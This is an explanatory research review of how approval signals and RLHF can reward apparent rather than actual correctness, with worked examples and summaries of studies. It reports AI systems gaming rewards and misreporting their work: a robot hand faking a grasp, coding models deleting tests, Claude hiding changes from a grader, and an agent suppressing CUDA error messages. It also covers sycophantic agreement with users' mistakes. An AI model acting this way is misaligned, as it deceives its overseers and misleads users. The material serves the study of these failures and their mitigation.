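# Do approval signals correct errors or reward apparent correctness? Evidence from AI training and human learning

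## What approval signals are and what is in dispute

An approval signal is any rating, comparison, click, praise or blame by which an evaluator, either a person or an AI model, marks an output or action as good or bad. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used such signals to train simulated robots. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while evaluators watched on video. Instead, it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth.

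In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the same method to teach another simulated robot to do backflips. An evaluator watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The robot learned from about 900 of these choices, which took the evaluator less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring rule for a backflip by hand, but it produced a clumsier flip. They then tested the method on eight robotics tasks that had a known score, which they hid from the learning system. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots that learned from the score itself.

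Approval can therefore teach a real skill or only the appearance of one. Correctness is whether an output is right by a standard independent of the evaluator's impression, such as an answer key or a full set of tests. Apparent correctness is how right the output looks to a given evaluator, with the time and information that evaluator has. An error is detectable if that evaluator would catch it under those conditions, and otherwise undetectable. The white lines left the hand's error unchanged but made it detectable by changing the conditions under which evaluators judged it.

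### How approval becomes training

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through a longer process. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers have since varied every step, but the original sequence is still useful for explaining the method.

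In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a large body of internet text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but a model that continues text well may still make up facts or ignore a request. People then write example answers, and developers fine-tune the model to imitate them. For InstructGPT, this step used about 13,000 prompts.

The next step is to collect preference data, which record which of two or more outputs an evaluator chose. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a looser way to collect approval, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that many chatbots show their users. OpenAI gave weight to this signal in a GPT-4o update, which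 it withdrew in April 2025 because the model flattered users.

People are too slow to judge every output that training generates, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each output a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns these numbers into probabilities:

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

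Here exp(r) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that A is chosen is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probabilities best fit the recorded choices. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

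The predicted chance that a person will prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 12 and 11 give the higher-scored answer the same 73% chance as scores of 2 and 1, so no particular score means "correct". Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point themselves, and set it at the average score of the contractors' example answers.

In the last step the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score higher. Developers subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In simplified form, training maximises

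average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for its outputs have moved from the old model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The reward model's scores are less reliable for outputs unlike those it was trained on. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains the penalty as a way to keep the language model near the range of outputs the reward model learned from.

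Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that a perfect optimiser of this objective would multiply the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescale. If β is 1 and answer A scores one point above answer B, the ratio of A's probability to B's rises by a factor of 2.72. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, so approval can only shift probability among answers that the model can already produce. Real training only approximates this result.

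### Checkable rewards and AI evaluators

Where a program can test the output, developers can replace the evaluator's impression with a checkable reward, which comes from a test, an answer key or a proof checker. Lambert's RLHF Book describes training on such rewards as the newest of the three methods that make up post-training, alongside fine-tuning on examples and training on preferences. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a checkable reward favours wrong answers, someone has specified the check badly, whereas a reward model that favours them may be accurately reproducing its evaluators' judgments.

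Checks have gaps too. Calvin University's lecture slides *Training Pipeline* note that a coding model can pass tests without solving the problem by deleting the tests or writing the expected outputs into the program. Anthropic (2026) reported that in some training exercises its model Claude hid code changes from the automated grader to pass. Still, fluency does not make a wrong answer more likely to pass a sound check.

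Much of the approval now comes from AI models. The newsletter Interconnects describes Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses for Claude, in which people write a list of principles and a language model decides which of two answers better fits one of the principles. In *Lecture 7* of a course on the subject, Lambert says the shift happened because AI feedback is cheaper and faster, and that it became workable only with models of GPT-4's class. The proportions of human and AI preference data used in the latest models are not public.

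### Where error can enter

RLHF involves three separate quantities: whether an output is correct, what an evaluator judges, and what the reward model predicts the evaluator would judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how closely these matched on programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average. The evaluators, students with programming experience, mostly relied on simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program. Wen and colleagues had too little data to train a reward model, so they imitated the evaluators with a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, even if it failed harder ones. The rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match, close to the 0.63 correlation between one evaluator's verdicts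 and another's. Actual correctness correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

Some error enters before raters compare the answers. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. It is only better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong. The instructions given to raters also matter. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when they collected training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

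Evaluators can also be less attached to their judgments than the data suggest. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers. In 200 cases, Wu then presented the rejected answer as the chosen one and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants did not notice the swap in 91% of these cases. One had picked a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then defended the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". The experiment shows how readily people find reasons to approve a faulty answer, but it does not show that stored labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice and a real platform would have stored the original click. A plainer sign of noise is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

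AI evaluators also have weaknesses. When Wu used explicit social pressure to get AI judges to abandon a choice, the median judge did so in 91% of cases. Wu tested models from 2024 and 2025, and developers don't have to argue with their judges, so the figure doesn't show how many AI labels are wrong.

The reward model adds a further layer by predicting evaluators' choices. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data 70% of the time. A reward model's single score combines everything that influenced the evaluator, including the helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length listed in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*. Wu trained reward models on a public dataset after reversing some of its labels at random. Reversing a tenth of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average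 score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong.

A point in favour of approval is that it is robust to evaluators' random errors, which largely cancel over thousands of comparisons. But when evaluators share an error, the reward model learns it as a preference.

Optimisation can then exploit gaps in the reward model. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they used only comparisons collected at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Adding comparisons of the agent's current behaviour helped prevent this.

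### Three claims about approval

An approval signal ranks outputs. Unlike a teacher's correction in the margin of an essay, it does not by itself identify the fault in the worse output or supply the right answer. A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, but such choices can be collected in large numbers. A reward model trained on many of them can learn that answers with invented facts tend to rank lower, even if no evaluator ever points to an invented fact.

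The question is how many errors remain when a model or a person learns from approval, and what share of those errors the evaluator would approve. That share is the false positive rate. People who disagree about approval are often defending different claims about these two quantities.

One claim is that approval removes errors. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. But InstructGPT was also fine-tuned on example answers, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to approval. The contractors who counted the made-up information could also count only what they noticed.

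Another claim is that approval leaves some errors uncorrected. If evaluators cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, and nothing else about the two sways them, they pick each about half the time. The reward model then learns to give both answers nearly the same score, so training does not favor the right one. Errors that evaluators can detect can also survive. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in a request.

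The most worrying claim is that approval makes errors harder to see. When a convincing wrong answer is easier to produce than a right one, training can favour the convincing one, as it did with the robot hand. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, the AI researcher Scott Emmons compares the problem to a child who has to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the couch. An agent can learn to hide errors through trial and error, without intending to deceive, and the mathematical definition that Emmons and his co-authors use does not refer to the agent's thoughts.

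All three claims can be true of the same training run. In a hypothetical run, a model gives 100 answers and the evaluator approves every correct one.

| | Correct | Wrong, evaluator notices | Wrong, evaluator approves | False positive rate | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 10 | 25% | 70 |
| After training that only removes errors | 84 | 6 | 10 | 63% | 94 |
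| After training that also disguises errors | 78 | 6 | 16 | 73% | 94 |

Training that only removes errors still raises the false positive rate, because it removes the errors that are easy to detect and so leaves a larger share that the evaluator misses. In this example, training that also disguises errors corrects 18 answers, leaves the ten undetectable errors unchanged and makes six visible errors convincing. The evaluator approves 94 answers either way, so telling the two outcomes apart requires an independent standard of correctness. Wen and colleagues compute the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which keeps the removal of easy errors from raising the rate.

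Public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake on some prompts and correction on others. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Because the model was told to write those replies, the figure describes the reward models and not how often a chatbot would agree unprompted. The researchers then had a model generate several answers of its own to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Generating more answers made the selected answer more likely to endorse the user's mistake on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely to where it favoured correction.

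## When selecting approved outputs removes errors: the theory

Approval training selects for outputs that evaluators approve, so those outputs become more common and others rarer. Whether this removes errors depends on how often evaluators approve correct outputs compared with wrong ones, which changes as selection continues.

### A worked example

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs. Sixty are correct, 25 have errors the evaluator can detect, and 15 have errors the evaluator cannot detect. The evaluator approves 90% of the correct outputs and, through carelessness, 10% of the outputs with detectable errors. The outputs with undetectable errors look just like correct ones, so the evaluator approves 90% of them too.

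Keeping only the approved outputs leaves, on average, 54 correct ones, 2.5 with detectable errors and 13.5 with undetectable errors. Correctness rises from 60% to 77%, but the false positive rate also rises, from 40% to about 78%. The evaluator approved 16 of the original 40 wrong outputs, and on a second look would approve 12.4 of those 16. As in the earlier table, the rate rises because few detectable errors remain.

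Training can repeat this step. Suppose the model learns to produce the three kinds of output in the proportions that survived, and the evaluator judges a fresh batch. Each round multiplies the share of each kind by its approval rate and then rescales. After n rounds, the correct share is

60 × 0.9^n / (60 × 0.9^n + 25 × 0.1^n + 15 × 0.9^n)

The detectable errors soon disappear. The numbers of correct outputs and undetectable errors fall at the same rate, so their ratio stays at 60 to 15, and the share of correct outputs cannot exceed 80% however long the process runs.

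The outcome is worse if undetectable errors look slightly better than correct outputs, perhaps because the errors are simpler or more confident. The table compares the original case with one in which the evaluator approves undetectable errors 95% of the time. The false positive and approval rates are for a new batch after the given number of rounds.

| Rounds | Correct (90% case) | False positive rate (90% case) | Correct (95% case) | False positive rate (95% case) | All outputs approved (95% case) |
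|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 42% | 71% |
| 1 | 77% | 78% | 76% | 82% | 88% |
| 2 | 80% | 88% | 78% | 93% | 91% |
| 10 | 80% | 90% | 70% | 95% | 92% |
| 26 | 80% | 90% | 49.5% | 95% | 93% |

A round of selection raises correctness only while the evaluator approves correct outputs more often than wrong ones. In the 95% case, the approval rate for wrong outputs passes the 90% rate for correct ones after two rounds. Correctness therefore peaks near 78% at round two and falls below 50% by round 26. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only approval would think the outputs were steadily improving.

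Repeated selection in the example is closely related to RLHF. Over n rounds, selection multiplies the share of each kind of output by its approval rate raised to the power n. The ideal RLHF optimiser multiplies the share by exp(r/β), where r is the output's score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The two are identical if r is the logarithm of the approval rate and β is 1/n, so more rounds of selection correspond to a weaker penalty.

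The example also assumes fixed approval rates, so it leaves out the effects of generalisation in real models. A model that learns to check its sources because evaluators caught some invented facts may also stop inventing facts they would have missed. It may also develop new kinds of convincing error that were absent from the first batch.

More formal models of repeated selection produce the same pattern. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a statistical model that is repeatedly retrained on its own outputs, using only those accepted by a verifier, which is a program or model that checks each output. With an unbiased verifier, the model keeps improving and converges on the truth. With a slightly biased verifier, it improves at first, then plateaus or declines, and with a strongly biased one it gets worse. The proof covers linear regression, which is far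 simpler than a language model.

A constant false positive rate can also do more damage over time. *NOVA* (2026) considers AI systems that search for new knowledge and keep whatever a verifier accepts. As new valid results become scarce, even a verifier with a low false positive rate can accept invalid results faster than valid ones. The verifier therefore has to become more accurate as the search continues.

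Detecting the errors that remain after selection requires a check that was not used in the selection. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines models that generate programs until one passes a set of tests. It evaluates the selected programs with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions of two standard sets of tests. Its authors note that they would have missed the remaining errors if they had used the original tests for both selection and evaluation.

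### Random and shared mistakes

An evaluator makes a random mistake when the cause has nothing to do with the output, such as a misclick or a lapse of attention. Another evaluator, or the same one on another day, would probably judge the output correctly. Evaluators share a mistake when something about the output misleads most of them in the same direction.

A majority vote corrects random mistakes. If evaluators choose the better of two answers 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 evaluators will choose it about 98% of the time. But if the worse answer is misleading enough that evaluators choose the better one only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. More votes give a more reliable measure of which answer evaluators prefer, whether or not it is the better one.

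A reward model averages preferences in a similar way. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if 60% of evaluators prefer one of two answers, the model learns to score that answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than the other, whether it is right or wrong.

In the worked example, a majority vote over three independent checks of each output would cut approval of detectable errors from 10% to 2.8% and raise approval of correct outputs and undetectable errors from 90% to 97.2%. One round of selection would then yield 79% correct outputs instead of 77%. Even unlimited checks would not raise this above 80%.

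Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments can even lower the share of approved answers that are correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 40% of a model's answers are correct, and a verifier always approves 90% of those and never approves the rest. Of the wrong answers, 60% are misleading and have a 75% chance of approval each time the verifier judges them. The other wrong answers have a 5% chance. After a single judgment, 56.1% of the approved answers are correct. If the verifier instead judges each answer many times and the majority decides, the figure falls to 50%, because a single judgment rejects a misleading answer 25% of the time, while the majority almost always approves it.

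Correcting mistakes that evaluators share therefore requires evaluators who make different mistakes, or better conditions for judging, such as the white lines that let evaluators see the robot hand's depth.

### When optimisation amplifies agreement

In the worked example, every output of a given kind has the same chance of approval, whereas a reward model scores each answer individually. Shapira and colleagues derive which behaviours become more common when training pushes toward high scores. They focus on sycophancy, particularly answers that endorse a user's false belief.

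For a given prompt, let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For the ideal optimiser, which weights each answer by exp(r/β), their main theorem gives

change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

The covariance (Cov) and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so training makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing answers have higher exponential weights on average. The theorem holds for any bounded feature of an answer, so A could also stand for correctness. Approval training then removes errors when correct answers have higher weights on average, and adds errors when wrong answers do.

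For a feature that is either present or absent, the change equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / average of exp(r/β)

Here p is the starting share of agreeing answers, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among them, and m₀ is the same average among the corrections. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 1, every correction scores 0, and β is 1. Then m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1, and agreement rises from 30% to 54%. If the model had started at 1% agreement, it would rise only to 2.7%. Training therefore adds little agreement when the model already answers confidently whatever the user suggests.

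When optimisation is weak (β is large), the weight exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the condition depends only on average scores. Agreement then increases if the agreeing answers score higher on average than the corrections. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these two averages the mean reward gap.

Strong optimisation can reverse the effect of training on agreement, because exponential weights magnify rare, very high scores. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. As an illustration, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine-tenths of the corrections score 0 and the remaining tenth, perhaps unusually well explained, score 5. Agreement has the higher average score, 1 against 0.5. Under weak optimisation (β = 10), the average weights are 1.11 for agreement and 1.06 for correction, so training increases agreement. Under stronger optimisation (β = 1), they are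 2.7 and 15.7, so training reduces it. The opposite can also happen, when a few very appealing sycophantic answers outweigh many good corrections. A small trial run therefore does not reliably predict the effect of heavier training.

A similar result covers best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Then

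change in the share of agreeing answers = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

This formula is exact if there are no ties, and it depends only on how the answers rank. When N is 16, selection makes an answer at the 99th percentile of scores about 14 times as likely as before, and a median answer about 2,000 times less likely. The properties of the selected answers therefore depend almost entirely on the top of the ranking.

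#### From evaluators' bias to the reward model's bias

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the preferences of the people who supplied the comparisons. They use mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it, because only these pairs directly compare agreement with correction. For each mixed pair, they take the log-odds that evaluators prefer the agreeing answer, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of that preference. They then average over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the evaluators exactly and data are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward gap.

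The average log-odds of agreement beating a correction can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose four-fifths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 80% of the time, and the other fifth are so blatantly wrong that they win once in 1,000 comparisons. Agreement then wins 64% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.27 because the near-certain losses lower the average so much. Weak optimisation would therefore reduce agreement. Knowing how often evaluators choose the sycophantic answer is not enough to predict whether training will increase or reduce sycophancy.

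Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, for example when evaluators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues prove that a bias toward agreement still produces a positive reward gap if the bias exceeds a bound set by the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. A smaller bias may not. In one of their examples with four possible answers, evaluators favour agreement by 0.316 in average log-odds, but the best-fitting reward model scores correction 0.066 higher than agreement.

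They also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is greater when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, as with thumbs-up buttons in a chatbot. A user who holds a false belief may prefer the answer that matches it, while an independent evaluator is less likely to share the belief.

#### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is

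λ = β × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the earlier example, where agreement rose from 30% to 54%, λ equals 1, which cancels the one-point advantage of the agreeing answers and returns agreement to 30%. Of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting model is the closest to the ordinary RLHF model in KL divergence. The aim is to block the added sycophancy while keeping as much as possible of what training achieved. Any sycophancy in the starting model remains.

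Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a single penalty that holds agreement constant on average. Both versions require a detector that recognises agreement and a way to know that the user's belief is false. People often imply a belief without stating it, and a soft endorsement can look neutral. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, which moves the original problem from the evaluator to the detector.

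#### What the tests cover

Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored agreeing replies higher on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The larger models did no better. The rate was slightly higher when the user asked whether the model was sure of a previous answer than when the user suggested a wrong answer at the outset. Part of the gap may come from style, because the instructions that produced agreeing replies may also have made them more encouraging, and the comparison did not control for length or tone.

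They also found that a public language model agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one pair of models. The best-of-N experiment described earlier is better evidence, because the sign of the reward gap predicted the direction of the change.

The claim that evaluators pass their bias to reward models remains theoretical, because the tests began with finished reward models and did not measure the bias of the evaluators. The proofs assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. The researchers did not train a model with their penalty. They do cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward lowered sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

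### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators cannot detect some errors because they never see the relevant facts. A chatbot may read web pages that its user does not open, and a coding agent may run hundreds of commands and report only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what models learn from RLHF in such cases.

In their model, an agent passes through a sequence of states, each with a true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which states could have produced them. When comparing two sets of observations, the evaluator prefers the one with the higher expected value under that belief. If each state always produces the same observation and the number of comparisons is unlimited, standard RLHF selects the agent whose work looks best on average, given the evaluator's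 beliefs.

Two errors can separate how the work looks from how good it is. The overestimation error is the amount by which the work looks better than it is, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse than it is. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to a reference agent, usually the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation: the agent's average overestimation error is higher than the reference agent's, and its work looks better.
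- Overjustification: the agent's average underestimation error is lower than the reference agent's, and its work is truly worse. It has paid too much to make a good impression.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work. The adviser learns more about that work, but no time is left to plan the next steps.

Their central theorem states that if RLHF selects an agent that is not truly the best, and the truly best agent does not look best, then the selected agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The selected agent looks better than the best agent but is actually worse, so the gap between its apparent and actual value must be larger. That gap equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error, so the selected agent must have more overestimation than the best agent, less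 underestimation or both.

#### Two software installations

In the first case, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA attempt loses 5 points, or 6 if the agent hides the error message by adding a few characters to the command. Half of all attempts fail. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried.

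In the second case, the agent has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Compared with installing only Python, adding NumPy is worth 5 points if it succeeds and loses 1 point if it fails, and half of all attempts fail. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if the installation fails. The agent can choose a detailed log that also reports success, but the clutter reduces the value to the evaluator by 1 point. When the log doesn't mention NumPy, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that it was installed successfully without a message.

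| Case | Agent's choice | True average value | Average value as it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA | Install and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| CUDA | Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| NumPy | Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 |
| NumPy | Install with the normal log | 2 | −0.25 |
| NumPy | Install with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the CUDA case, hiding errors looks best to the evaluator. A hidden failure has a true value of −5, including the point for the drivers. But the silent log could also mean that the agent stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, so the evaluator values the log at −2. This overestimates the outcome by 3 points in the half of cases that fail, or 1.5 on average, which is deceptive inflation. RLHF would select the honest log only if the evaluator believed that more than five-sixths of silent logs hide a failure.

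Distrust can also make RLHF select the wrong behavior. In the NumPy case, a distrustful evaluator gives little credit for a success that leaves a silent log, so RLHF selects the detailed log even though the evaluator would rather not see it. This is called overjustification. If the evaluator instead believes that more than 30% of silent logs mean success, RLHF selects an agent that skips NumPy altogether and gets credit for the silent log. No level of trust leads RLHF to the best choice, the normal log, because skipping NumPy produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible failure.

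Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by simulation. They trained a reward model on the choice probabilities of a simulated evaluator and calculated the best behaviour under that reward. As they varied the evaluator's suspicion and the penalty for hiding errors, the agent's behaviour in the CUDA case changed exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy case had four exceptions. These are very small problems with simulated evaluators, so they confirm the calculations but do not show how often trained language models behave this way.

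#### What modelling the evaluator's beliefs could repair

RLHF goes wrong in these cases partly because it treats the evaluator's choices as if they were based on everything that happened. If the training system were given what the evaluator believes after seeing each log, it could search for true values that would explain the choices. Lang and colleagues simulated four settings in which standard RLHF failed to find the best behaviour. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three of them.

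The remaining failure was the CUDA case in the table. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. A reward function that gives a very high value to success with errors suppressed, and a correspondingly low value to success with errors shown, fits every choice, and more comparisons of the same kind would not rule it out. That reward function encourages the agent to suppress errors.

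Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine the true values, up to a constant, only if every change to the values would alter at least one log's expected value. This condition holds in the NumPy case but not in the CUDA case. One of the three successes was also a version of the CUDA case, and the researchers attribute its good result to luck because the ambiguity remained. They also construct an example in which some reward functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF.

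When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of evaluators' beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But that model is hard to build, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what evaluators expect about the features they care about. Other options are to show evaluators everything in a sample of cases, or to let them question the agent about what they could not see, which helps only if the agent answers truthfully.

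### Goodhart's law and the rise and fall of reward

The problem remains even when the evaluator sees everything and judges perfectly, because training optimises a reward model that only approximates the evaluator. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports an early systematic measurement of the effect in language models.

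Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, simple formulas fit the gold score well:

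best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a sets how much early optimisation helps and b sets how quickly the benefit runs out. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks halfway to the distance at which the entire gain disappears, while with reinforcement learning it peaks about 37% of the way. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

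Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores, and training on more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Optimising a larger language model against the same proxy brought smaller gains, since the model was better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at about the same distance from the starting model. The KL penalty, which developers use to limit this problem, had only the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

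Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise vary by the same amount. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, so each extra proxy point brings half a gold point on average. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. This holds when the gold scores follow a normal distribution and the noise is either normal or small and bounded.

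Using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, Gao and colleagues call this slower progress regressional Goodhart. They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In causal Goodhart, the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for example, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the model manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their GPT-3-era models too weak for that and cautioned that their formulas may fail for more capable ones.

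Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons can delay the fall. If developers divide training into k stages and retrain before each one, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of b × d × log k, assuming a and b stay the same at every stage. Retraining does not recover the progress lost to random noise.

The experiment leaves out the evaluator's errors because it treats the gold model's score as the truth. Gao and colleagues call this omission their main limitation and give the robot hand as an example of such an error. New labels from the same people bring the reward model closer to those people's judgments but don't correct errors in the judgments themselves.

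Later work found over-optimisation in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Lang and colleagues show that their results on partly informed evaluators also extend to direct methods.

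Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examined how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They prove, for a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Moving further from the starting model than about log M therefore brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. The returns to data diminish quickly: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

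Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score each proxy could reach closely followed the square root of log M. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was somewhat looser. The gold model again defined the right answer, so the design excluded shared error. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

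## Experiments on whether approval training makes wrong answers more convincing

In their over-optimisation experiments, Gao, Aouad and their colleagues treated a reward model's scores as the truth, so they could not show whether training misleads people. A test of that needs human evaluators, an answer key hidden from them, and the same model before and after training. Wen and colleagues ran this test on reading comprehension and on the programming problems described earlier. A year later, other researchers examined the training code and argued that Wen's result came largely from faults in the set-up, but the two groups did not reach agreement.

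### How the models were trained and judged

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question. Of the four answer options, Wen and colleagues kept only the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it.

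Both models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Llama 2 answered the reading questions after fine-tuning on 531 example answers with arguments. DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs after fine-tuning on about 2,100 correct solutions. Reinforcement learning then trained Llama 2, in separate runs, to score highly with each of two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on about 8,500 answers to questions of this kind. The general one learned from about 39,000 choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. For programming, the reward was the rule described earlier, based on the two easiest tests (those the starting model's programs passed most often).

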